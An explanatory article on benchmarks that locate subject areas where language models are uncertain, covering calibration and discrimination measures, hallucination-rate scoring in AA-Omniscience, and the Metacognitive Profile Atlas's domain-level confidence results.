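# Benchmarks that locate the knowledge areas where language models are uncertain

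## What it means for a model to be uncertain about a subject

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It answers a question by producing one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, or items, with reference answers. Most benchmarks give each model a single score, usually its accuracy, which is the share of items it answered correctly. Some have the narrower purpose of finding the subject areas, or domains, in which a model's answers are unreliable, and whether anything in its output gives warning of that.

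### Answering from memory

A language model acquires its knowledge in training, which starts with pretraining. In this stage, the developer adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning then trains the model to follow instructions, often using human ratings. Without a search tool, the model answers questions on any subject from its parameters alone. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* explains that the model predicts plausible continuations and does not retrieve verified facts. A false answer can therefore be as fluent as a true one.

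A model's uncertainty about a fact depends a good deal on how often the fact occurs in the training text. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound on errors in a simplified setting with arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that follow no pattern. After pretraining, the rate of false answers should be at least roughly the fraction of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If a fifth of birthdays appear once, the model should answer at least about a fifth of birthday questions falsely. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong. The bound applies to models before fine-tuning, which removes some of these errors. It is still a reason to expect error rates to differ between subjects, since some fields consist largely of details repeated in thousands of documents and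 others of details rarely recorded more than once.

An overall score hides differences between subjects. A model that answers 90% of law items and 50% of medical items correctly scores 70% on a test with equal numbers of each, and so does a model that scores 70% on both. Averaging confidence measures hides these differences too. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) measured how well Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.712 overall, but 0.889 on applied and professional subjects and 0.485 on natural science. The run covered only 981 of the 1,500 items, and Cacioli treats profiles of single models as exploratory.

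### Three senses of "uncertain"

Benchmark papers use "uncertain" to mean at least three things. A model may often be *wrong* in a subject. It may *signal doubt* about the subject by declining to answer or by attaching low confidence to its answers. Or its doubt may *match its errors*, so that the answers it hedges are mostly the wrong ones.

The doubt a model expresses may not match its accuracy or its consistency. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked an open-weight model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates and never said it didn't know. A model could also hedge every chemistry answer, including the correct ones, which would not help its user choose which answers to trust.

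Accuracy alone can favor the model that gives more wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. But o4-mini answered nearly every question, and more than three quarters of its answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, either by declining to answer or by replying that it did not know. Accuracy counts an abstention the same as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise the score but never lower it. Other scores distinguish the two, including the net score (right answers minus wrong ones) and the hallucination rate (the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct).

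### Missing knowledge and questions with no settled answer

Doubt is sometimes the right response. Amayuelas, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge of Knowledge*, collected 6,363 questions that nobody can answer definitively and sorted them into six kinds:

- questions about the future, such as which stock will perform best over the next ten years
- unsolved problems, such as whether one physical theory can explain everything
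- matters of opinion, such as how to describe happiness
- questions with a false assumption
- counterfactuals, such as what would have followed had the United States lost its War of Independence
- underspecified questions, such as the exact weight of a watermelon

A model can know a subject well and still be uncertain about a question in it, because the question has no settled answer or has one the model could not have learned. If a benchmark mixes such questions with ordinary factual ones, a domain can look weak because it contains more of them. A test for missing knowledge therefore needs questions with one settled answer that the model could in principle have learned. Some benchmarks deliberately include unanswerable questions. MetaMedQA, a medical benchmark, contains fictional cases for which "don't know" is the correct choice. These cases test whether a model recognizes when it cannot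 answer, rather than how much medicine it knows.

The same distinction makes it harder to infer doubt from a model's probabilities. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples. Suppose a model writes that Vänern is the largest lake in Finland, with a probability of 5% on "Finland". The low probability is a warning that the model may be wrong, because only one country is correct (Sweden). Suppose instead it writes that Sweden has beautiful lakes, with 5% on "lakes". This low probability means little, because "landscapes" or "cities" would also have fit. Uncertainty that comes from not knowing something knowable is called *epistemic*, and uncertainty that comes from the text having several possible continuations is called *aleatoric*.

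To separate uncertainty caused by missing knowledge (epistemic) from uncertainty inherent in the text (aleatoric), Ahdritz and colleagues compared a small model with a larger one. When the small model spread its probability over many possible next tokens and the larger one was almost certain, they labeled the small model's uncertainty epistemic. These labels can be wrong because the larger model also has gaps in its knowledge.

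### How to obtain a confidence signal

Error is visible from the answers alone. Doubt needs a signal, and researchers draw on four main sources.

**Abstention** is the simplest signal of uncertainty. The prompt allows "I don't know", and the researcher counts how often the model gives that reply. The signal has only two values, and a sensible rate of abstention depends on the scoring. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, the model should answer only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. If wrong answers lose nothing, it should always answer. A model that seldom abstains may therefore be following the incentives of its training, even if other signals would show that it is uncertain.

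**Verbalized confidence** is the confidence a model states in words or numbers when asked, typically on a scale from 0 to 100. Measuring it takes one response and no access to the model's internals. The numbers tend to be high and to cluster on a few values. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey, cites an experiment in which more than 75% of responses on the 0–100 scale fell on just three values. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (Steyvers, Belem and Smyth, 2025) found that the confidence scores of GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B clustered around figures such as 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95. Changing the prompt does not reliably fix the overconfidence, according to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026).

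A language model assigns a probability to every token it might produce, so researchers can use the probabilities of its answers to measure its uncertainty. On a multiple-choice question, they can read the probability of each answer letter directly. For a longer answer, *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so a two-token answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 gets √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. Other measures include answer entropy, which measures how spread out the probability is over the possible answers, and prediction sets, which list every answer that remains plausible.

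There is decent evidence that these probabilities indicate whether an answer is correct. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) ranked the answers of four small open-weight models (7 to 9 billion parameters) by average log-probability and split each ranking into quarters. Accuracy rose with each higher quarter, for all four models and on both question sets. But the method needs access to the probabilities, and fine-tuning can distort them, sometimes so much that verbalized confidence is better calibrated.

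**Agreement among repeated answers** needs no such access. The researcher asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the generation, and records how often the most common answer appears. Six matching answers out of ten give a score of 0.6. The three birthdays above would score one third, indicating uncertainty that the model's wording did not express. The method multiplies the computation needed, and free-form answers require a judgment about whether two wordings mean the same thing. Steyvers and colleagues used another language model for this. Agreement doesn't guarantee truth, since a model can repeat the same falsehood ten times, and agreement scores were overconfident in their data too.

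Different signals of a model's uncertainty are not interchangeable. Steyvers and colleagues trained models to give better confidence scores for single answers, but this did not reliably improve the models' ability to pick which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. Training on the comparison did not reliably improve the scores either. When a benchmark reports that a model's confidence is poor in some domain, the result therefore applies primarily to the signal the benchmark used.

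### Calibration and discrimination

Two measures describe how well doubt matches errors, and they can disagree.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right. Of the answers to which a well-calibrated model gives 90%, nine in ten are correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, compares each bin's accuracy with its average confidence, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

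$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$. Zero is perfect, and larger values are worse.

*Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Its standard measure is the Type-2 AUROC, short for the area under the Type-2 receiver operating characteristic curve. Psychologists devised it to study people's judgments of their own performance, a literature that Fleming and Lau (2014) review in *How to measure metacognition*. "Type 1" refers to performance on the task itself, "Type 2" to the judgment about that performance. The measure is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. To compute it, pair every correct answer with every wrong answer. If $P$ is the number of pairs, $C$ the number in which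 the correct answer has the higher confidence, and $T$ the number of ties, then

$$\text{Type-2 AUROC}=\frac{C+\tfrac{1}{2}T}{P}$$

The half credit for ties is a necessary convention because, without it, a model that gave every answer the same confidence would score 0 instead of 0.5.

Discrimination depends only on the order of the confidence values, so a general tendency toward high or low confidence does not affect it. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) describes an extreme case, a participant who gives 99% confidence to every wrong answer and a higher value to every right one. This participant discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated. Cacioli describes the opposite case, a model that reports 90% confidence on every item and is right on 90% of them. Its ECE is near zero, but its confidence does not help identify the wrong answers.

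### A worked example

Suppose a model answers ten law questions and ten geography questions, and states a confidence of either 90% or 70% in each answer.

| Stated confidence | Law: right | Law: wrong | Geography: right | Geography: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 70% | 0 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The model answers 4 of 10 questions correctly in law (40%) and 8 of 10 in geography (80%). Its average confidence is 80% in both subjects, because each has five answers at 90% and five at 70%. Its confidence alone therefore shows no difference between the two subjects.

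To measure calibration, we can treat each confidence level as a bin. In law, the 90% bin has an accuracy of 80%, a gap of 0.1, and the 70% bin has an accuracy of zero, a gap of 0.7. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.40. In geography, both bins have an accuracy of 80%, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.10. The ECE also depends on how the bins are chosen. If all of a subject's answers go in one wide bin, the ECE drops to zero for geography but stays at 0.40 for law.

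For discrimination, law has 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 20, and the other 4 are ties. Counting each tie as half, the score is (20 + 2)/24 ≈ 0.92. Geography has 8 × 2 = 16 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 4, the wrong answer in 4, and 8 are ties, so the score is (4 + 4)/16 = 0.50, no better than guessing.

Law is the weaker subject by accuracy and ECE, but geography is weaker by type-2 AUROC. The difference matters to a user who keeps only the answers given with 90% confidence. In law, this filter discards only wrong answers and raises accuracy from 40% to 80%. In geography, it discards four correct answers and accuracy stays at 80%.

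Similar reversals occur in real results. Steyvers and colleagues report that, before any extra training, GPT-4.1-mini had better discrimination on MetaMedQA (0.71) than on TruthfulQA (0.67), a test of common misconceptions, but its ECE was more than twice as large on MetaMedQA (0.23 against 0.10).

The geography figure also rests on only two wrong answers, a weakness that comes with high accuracy. If the model had given one of them 70% confidence instead of 90%, the Type-2 AUROC would have been 0.75.

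## AA-Omniscience: 6,000 questions with a penalty for wrong answers

AA-Omniscience is a set of difficult factual questions on which a wrong answer lowers a model's score by as much as a right answer raises it. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, released it in November 2025. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe the design and compare 36 models in *AA-Omniscience*. Their main score reflects both a model's factual knowledge and how often it declines to answer when it lacks that knowledge. They also report results by subject and advise users to choose a model by its score in the field they need. The subject scores are harder to interpret than the overall scores because of how Artificial Analysis selected the questions and because each subject has far fewer of them.

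### Writing and filtering the questions

The questions cover 42 topics in six domains: business; health; law; software engineering; humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues chose these domains mainly for their economic importance. Together they accounted for 44% of US wages in 2024, and people working in them increasingly use language models. The work also depends on precise facts, so a model's factual errors do real damage.

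An automated agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, such as official documentation. It then revised or discarded many of them, and people reviewed the results. Each question had to have one correct answer that was short and exact, such as a name, date or number, and that only an expert would be likely to know. It also had to test knowledge of the subject rather than of a particular document. Law is a partial exception, since knowing the law includes knowing what a given section of a statute provides.

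Some revisions show the agent's criteria. The question "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It dropped a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last changed, because the answer is a fact about a web page rather than Python.

Artificial Analysis also ran the questions on models from many leading labs and used the results to keep the set difficult. Little of the difficulty comes from recent events, because fewer than 2% of the questions depend on information first published in 2025. A model with older training data is therefore at only a slight disadvantage.

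### The instruction and the four grades

The model answers without a search tool or reference text. In the prompt, Artificial Analysis names the topic, asks for only the answer, and tells the model to say so if it does not know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer".

A second language model then compares the answer with the reference answer and assigns one of four grades. At launch the grader was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed with human graders more closely than the three other models Jackson and colleagues tried. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8.

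| Grade | Example answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24.8 | +1 |
| Partially correct | 25 | 0 |
| Incorrect | 28.0 | −1 |
| Not attempted | Not certain of the exact value | 0 |

The grades don't distinguish degrees of doubt. In another example from the grading instructions, the question is who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment, and the correct answer is Carl Ginet. If a model replies that it doesn't know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet, the grader should mark the question as not attempted. The hedged guess scores zero, although it would help a user more than a bare "I don't know".

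The instructions are also inconsistent in places. They require numbers to match the reference answer to its last significant figure, but one example counts 1.75 meters as correct when the reference height is 1.73.

### Net score and hallucination rate

Let $c$ be the number of correct answers, $p$ the partially correct ones, $i$ the incorrect ones and $a$ the questions not attempted. The main score, which Jackson and colleagues called the Omniscience Index and Artificial Analysis now calls the net score, is

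$$\text{net score}=100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

It runs from −100, for a model that gets everything wrong, to 100. Zero means as many right answers as wrong ones. The hallucination rate is

$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

Claude 4.1 Opus, an Anthropic model, had the highest net score at launch, 4.8. It answered 36% of the questions correctly, and subtracting the net score from that figure gives its share of wrong answers, 31.2%. The remaining 33% or so of its responses were abstentions or partially correct answers. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the 64% of responses that were not fully correct, works out to 31.2/64, or about 49%. Artificial Analysis' announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), gives 48%, and rounding in the accuracy figure could explain the difference.

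The same arithmetic connects the three measures for any model. With accuracy $A$, hallucination rate $H$ and net score $S$ all in percent,

$$S=A-\frac{H\,(100-A)}{100}$$

Any two of them therefore determine the third.

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, so a low rate doesn't mean that users can trust the model's answers. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, had a rate of only 26% at launch because it often abstained when it didn't know. But its accuracy was 16%. Wrong answers made up 26% of the other 84%, or about 22% of all responses, so it gave more wrong answers than right ones. Among answers that the grader marked correct or incorrect, 58% of Haiku's were wrong, compared with 46% for Claude 4.1 Opus.

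A model can achieve a very low hallucination rate by answering very few questions. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, as having the lowest rate, at 1%. It must have declined, or only partly answered, nearly every question it did not answer correctly.

The hallucination rate can also rise when a model learns something. Suppose a model answers 500 of 1,000 questions correctly and 300 wrongly, and abstains on 200. Its hallucination rate is 300/500, or 60%. If a new version correctly answers 100 of the 200 questions the old one skipped, and still gives the same 300 wrong answers, the rate rises to 300/400, or 75%. The net score correctly rises by 10 points.

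### When an answer is worth the risk

Suppose a model's best answer has a probability $q$ of being right, and a wrong answer costs $k$ points. Answering then earns $q-k(1-q)$ points on average, while abstaining earns zero. Answering is the better choice when

$$q>\frac{k}{1+k}$$

In AA-Omniscience $k$ is 1, which gives the familiar threshold of 50%.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold $t$ first, then deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake so that answering is worthwhile only above that threshold. A threshold of 75% needs a penalty of 3 points, and one of 90% needs a penalty of 9. They also recommend stating the threshold in the instructions so that a model can adjust its behavior to it.

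The AA-Omniscience prompt does not state that a wrong answer cancels out a right one. A model could reasonably interpret the prompt as a request to answer only when almost certain. It would then skip questions where its confidence was between 50% and, say, 90%, which would lower its expected score even if its confidence was perfectly calibrated. The net score therefore depends partly on how a model interprets a vague instruction.

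Jackson and colleagues raise a different objection to their own penalty. A model that declined every question would score zero, which would have put it fourth out of 36 at launch. Even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions, and the next most cautious 65%, but they suggest that a future version could deduct only half a point for a wrong answer. A model that answered everything and got half of it right would then score 25 instead of 0, and the threshold for answering would fall to one third.

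The choice of penalty can change the ranking. The table shows the launch answers of four models, rescored using the published accuracy figures and hallucination rates. "High" is the amount of reasoning GPT-5 did before answering.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Score, penalty 0.5 | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 20 | 5 | −58 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 19 | 0 | −78 |
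| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 5 | −6 | −50 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 14 | −10 | −109 |

With the actual penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, Haiku beats GPT-5. If the penalty were half a point, GPT-5 would be well ahead of Haiku. If it were 3 points, Haiku would come first of the four models because it gave the fewest wrong answers. A user for whom mistakes are serious should therefore look at accuracy and wrong answers separately. This rescoring assumes that the models would give the same answers under every penalty, but they might have answered differently if the prompt had stated the penalty.

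### The launch results

Only three of the 36 models scored above zero in November 2025: Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and xAI's Grok 4. Claude's score was mainly due to a low hallucination rate, while the other two scored well mainly because of high accuracy.

General ability did not predict the net score well. Llama 3.1 405B, an older open-weight model from Meta, outscored Kimi K2 Thinking, which did better on most other tests. Larger open-weight models tended to have higher accuracy but not consistently lower hallucination rates.

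No model led in every domain. Claude 4.1 Opus came first in law, software engineering, and humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. A smaller model, Grok 4 Fast, ranked sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues conclude that models for specialized uses must be evaluated in the relevant domain.

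### Later models and version 1.1

Scores rose quickly over the following year. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a net score of 40 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 7 points above the previous leader, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Most of the gain came from higher accuracy. OpenAI's improvement in September came mainly from its model abstaining more often. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, and its accuracy was 4 points higher.

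More knowledge did not always improve the net score. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 65.4% for Fable 5. But Fable 5.1 also had a higher hallucination rate, 72.6% compared with 63.6%, which works out to wrong answers on 23.8% of all questions, compared with 22.0%. The extra wrong answers cancelled the 1.8-point gain from right answers, so both models scored about 43.

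Fable 5 had scored only 40 in June. Between June and September, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the grading model with GPT-5.6 Luna. Fable 5's hallucination rate in June was 55%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*. Together with the score of 40, this implies an accuracy of about 61% and about 21% wrong answers. By September the share of wrong answers had barely changed, but accuracy was 4 points higher. We would expect this if the new grader accepted some answers that the old one had marked as partially correct or not attempted. Artificial Analysis does not explain this model's rise, but it did report that the better grading slightly raised scores in general. A difference of a few points between scores from different months may therefore come from the grading rather than the models.

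In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions on the same 42 topics. The company removed the 600 questions it had already published and others that had become too easy, corrected questions that were ambiguous or had errors, and added new ones. Most models score lower on the new set because it is harder, and Artificial Analysis warns against comparing scores across versions.

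At the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon have come out since, so the order at the top may have changed.

Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, but it also gave many more wrong answers. Its accuracy was 68%, the highest of any model, which implies that 22% of its responses were wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate was 11%, so its accuracy must have been about 59%, with about 5% of its responses wrong. When Gemini 4 Carbon gave a definite answer, it was right about 93% of the time, compared with about 76% for Fable 5.1. If each wrong answer lost half a point, the two would score almost the same, with about 56 for Gemini 4 Carbon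 and 57 for Fable 5.1. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had a hallucination rate of 4%. A year earlier, the lowest rate among the launch models was 26%, on the easier version of the test.

### Why scores in different domains are not comparable

The benchmark can't reliably show which subjects models know least about, because Artificial Analysis filtered the questions for difficulty.

Suppose the agent writes 1,000 questions on law and 1,000 on health, and a typical model can answer 80% of the law questions but only 40% of the health questions. The developers then remove easy questions until accuracy is 40% in both domains. Health is already at 40%, so they remove only law questions. They keep all 200 difficult ones and 133 of the 800 easy ones, since 133 is 40% of 333. The model now scores the same in both domains, although it could answer twice as many of the original law questions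 as health questions.

The real filter may not have made the domains so equal. Jackson and colleagues do not state the cutoff or whether it was the same in every domain. But any gap between a model's scores in law and health could come from the filter as easily as from the model. The filter also tends to keep questions with faulty reference answers, because models fail those too.

Comparisons between models within one domain are safer, because every model answers the same questions. Artificial Analysis presents its domain results this way, in a chart that colors each domain separately, from green for the highest-scoring model to red for the lowest. A green cell for law means that a model does better than its competitors on these law questions. Law may still be one of that model's weak subjects, because the best model would be green even if all of them did badly.

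Even these comparisons may not be entirely fair. Discarding questions because certain models answered them correctly lowers those models' scores more than other models' scores. Jackson and colleagues also acknowledge that GPT-5's role in writing the questions could favor models from the same family, if the wording suits them. They suggest using several models to write future questions.

The domains are narrower than their names suggest. All the questions are in English, and many of the sources come from the United States, the United Kingdom and other English-speaking countries, so a high score in law is weak evidence that a model knows Brazilian or Japanese law.

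For some recent models, a domain score also combines answers from more than one model. Anthropic's safety system can redirect sensitive requests from Claude Fable 5 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis reported in June that this happened on 9% of the AA-Omniscience questions, or about 540 of the 6,000. The system targets areas such as biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so the redirected questions are unlikely to be spread evenly across domains. If they all came from health and from science, engineering and mathematics, Opus 4.8 would have answered more than a quarter of the questions in those two domains.

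### How much of a domain score is chance

Artificial Analysis runs each model through the questions once. To justify this, Jackson and colleagues ran some models ten times and found that the standard deviation of the score was below 0.005, or less than half a point on the 100-point scale. The 0.005 must refer to a scale from −1 to 1, because one question out of 6,000 is worth 0.017 points on the 100-point scale, and a deviation of 0.005 there would be less than one question.

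Those repetitions all used the same questions. They show how much a model's answers vary from run to run, but not how much its score would change if the agent had written a different set of law questions. For a claim about a model's knowledge of law, the second kind of variation matters more, and a standard formula gives an estimate of it. Each question contributes +1, 0 or −1. If $r$ is the share of right answers, $w$ the share of wrong ones and $n$ the number of questions, the standard error of the net score is

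$$\mathrm{SE}=100\sqrt{\frac{r+w-(r-w)^2}{n}}$$

For Claude 4.1 Opus at launch, $r$ was 0.36 and $w$ was 0.312, so the square root of the numerator is about 0.82 and the standard error is roughly 82 divided by the square root of $n$. The table assumes that the six domains are equal in size, that the 42 topics are also equal in size, and that the model's overall rates apply in every domain and topic.

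| Part of version 1 | Questions | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | 6,000 | 1.1 | ±2.1 |
| One domain | 1,000 | 2.6 | ±5.1 |
| Public sample | 600 | 3.3 | ±6.5 |
| One topic | 140 | 6.9 | ±13.6 |
| One domain in the public sample | 100 | 8.2 | ±16 |
| One topic in the public sample | 14 | 22 | ±43 |

The true margins are probably somewhat wider, because the formula treats the questions as independent. Several may come from the same source, and a model that answers one of those correctly is more likely to answer the others correctly.

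Claude 4.1 Opus's overall score of 4.8 is clearly above zero by this estimate. Grok 4's score is not, because its published accuracy and hallucination rate put it between 0 and about 1, well within the margin.

Which model leads in each domain is less certain than which leads overall. The error in the difference between two models depends on how often they fail on the same questions. For Claude 4.1 Opus and Grok 4, the standard error of the difference in one domain is about 3.8 points if their results are unrelated and about 2.7 if they have a correlation of 0.5. If Claude were really 4 points better in every domain, Grok would still lead by chance in any given domain 7% to 15% of the time, and in at least two of the six 6% to 22% of the time. Grok's lead in two domains is therefore some, but not firm, evidence that it was really stronger there. One could check this directly by splitting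 each domain's questions into random halves and seeing whether the same model led in both.

Version 1.1 has half as many questions (3,000), with about 500 per domain and 71 per topic. For Fable 5.1, the standard error is about 3.7 points in a domain and 10 in a topic. For Gemini 4 Carbon, it is about 2.6 and 7, because its results vary less from question to question. On the full set, both models' standard errors are between 1 and 2 points. Gemini 4 Carbon's overall lead of 6 points is too large to be due to chance, but the 2-point difference between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 could easily be chance.

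Artificial Analysis publishes some of the questions so that developers can test their own models. When it launched version 1.1, the net scores of 86 models on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average. The public questions are therefore a good guide to a model's overall score. However, a high correlation is easier to obtain when models vary as widely in ability as these do. If the standard deviation of their scores were 25 points, a correlation of 0.991 would still leave typical discrepancies of about 3 points for individual models.

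The close match may also partly reflect how the public questions were chosen. For version 1, Jackson and colleagues chose them so that results would closely follow those on the full set, and Artificial Analysis may have done the same for version 1.1. Neither the correlation nor the average difference applies to single subjects, and Jackson and colleagues warn that domain and topic results from the version 1 public sample are unreliable.

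## The Metacognitive Profile Atlas: confidence by subject in 33 models

AA-Omniscience records whether a model answers or abstains, but not how sure it is of the answers it gives. The Metacognitive Profile Atlas records this confidence as well. (In psychology, "metacognition" means judging one's own thinking.) Cacioli had 33 models answer up to 1,500 multiple-choice questions each and rate their confidence in every answer from 0 to 100. For each model in each of six domains, Cacioli then computed Type-2 AUROC, the chance that a right answer got higher confidence than a wrong one.

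Some of the differences between domains are fairly well supported when averaged over all the models. The evidence is much weaker for the profile of any single model, which someone choosing a model for legal or medical work would want.

### The questions and the models

The questions come from MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a widely used test of general knowledge. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) describes 15,908 four-choice questions in 57 subjects. Students gathered them from free online sources, such as practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. The subjects range from elementary mathematics to professional law. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would answer about 90% of the questions correctly. Crowd workers without special training answered 34.5% correctly and the largest GPT-3 model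 43.9%, compared with 25% for random guessing. In the Atlas, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 95% correctly.

Hendrycks and colleagues had already compared confidence with accuracy by subject, and found that GPT-3's average confidence differed from its accuracy by as much as 24 percentage points in some subjects. This gap measures calibration, whereas the Atlas measures discrimination.

Cacioli sorted MMLU's subjects into six domains and took 250 questions from each. For example, Applied/Professional includes law, medicine and accounting, and Formal Reasoning includes abstract algebra and formal logic. Each model answered each question once, with randomness turned off, but twelve runs stopped early because the testing platform timed out. The shortest had 598 answers.

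The models come from eight families and range from Gemma 3 1B, a Google model with a billion parameters, to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. They include none of the models that led AA-Omniscience in late 2026.

### Which domains came out best and worst

Confidence was most informative on Applied/Professional questions, where the models' average Type-2 AUROC was 0.750. It was least informative in Natural Science (0.662) and Formal Reasoning (0.655). The last column of the table pools the answers of all 33 models.

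| Domain | Mean Type-2 AUROC | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Applied/Professional | 0.750 | 17.2% |
| Factual | about 0.70 | 11.5% |
| Social | about 0.70 | 16.7% |
| Humanities | about 0.69 | 7.8% |
| Natural Science | 0.662 | 13.6% |
| Formal Reasoning | 0.655 | 15.4% |

Cacioli tested the ordering with a Friedman test, which ranks the six domains within each model and checks whether their average ranks differ by more than chance would produce. They did (χ² = 28.26 with 5 degrees of freedom, p < 0.0001). Cacioli also bootstrapped the data, redrawing it at random many times. Applied/Professional ranked first in every redraw, while Formal Reasoning ranked in the bottom two in 93% of them and Natural Science in 92%.

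Comparing the six domains in pairs gives a more modest result. With 15 pairs to test, a few differences will look significant by luck, so Cacioli applied Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are more tests. After the correction, Applied/Professional reliably beat Formal Reasoning, Natural Science, Social and Humanities, but not Factual, and no other two domains reliably differed. The data support the claim that models' doubts are better placed on professional questions than on most others, but don't show that formal reasoning or science is a special weakness.

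The ordering holds when Cacioli leaves out the least precise scores or gives them less weight. But the 33 models answered the same questions, and eight of them come from Anthropic, so they are not the independent pieces of evidence that the Friedman test assumes. Testing the ordering on a benchmark with different questions would be a stronger check, and Cacioli names whether it would hold there as the main open question. There is little other evidence that the quality of models' confidence varies by domain. In their survey, Liu and colleagues cite only early evidence, from another of Cacioli's studies, on trivia questions.

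### Difficulty does not explain the ordering

In people, Type-2 AUROC depends strongly on how well they perform the task. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) found this dependence in many of the 17 measures it compared. Easier questions generally give higher scores, so a domain could rank first in the Atlas only because its questions were easy.

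Applied/Professional had the highest AUROC even though it also had the most wrong answers. Humanities had fewer than half as many wrong answers but ranked fourth by AUROC. Social had almost the same error rate as Applied/Professional, but its AUROC was about 0.05 lower.

Some other property of the questions could still be responsible. In the first version of the Atlas, Cacioli suggested that a professional question often depends on a specific fact that the model may or may not know, whereas in mathematics a model can work smoothly through every step and still reach a wrong answer. Another suggestion was that developers use a lot of professional material in fine-tuning. The Atlas contains only answers and stated confidence, which aren't enough to determine which of these explanations is right.

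### Why one model's profile is unreliable

To test the profiles, Cacioli randomly split each model's questions in every domain into two halves, computed the six AUROC values from each half, and correlated the two sets. If a model has stable strengths and weaknesses, the same domains should have high AUROC values in both halves. Over many random splits, the median correlation was only 0.16. A domain where a model looks weak in one half will often look ordinary, or even strong, in the other.

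Half a test is less reliable than a whole one, and the standard Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this. It puts the reliability of the full profile at

$$\frac{2\times 0.16}{1+0.16}\approx 0.28$$

By the same formula, reaching a reliability of 0.8, a common standard for tests, would take about ten and a half times as many questions, or nearly 16,000 per model. MMLU contains about that many.

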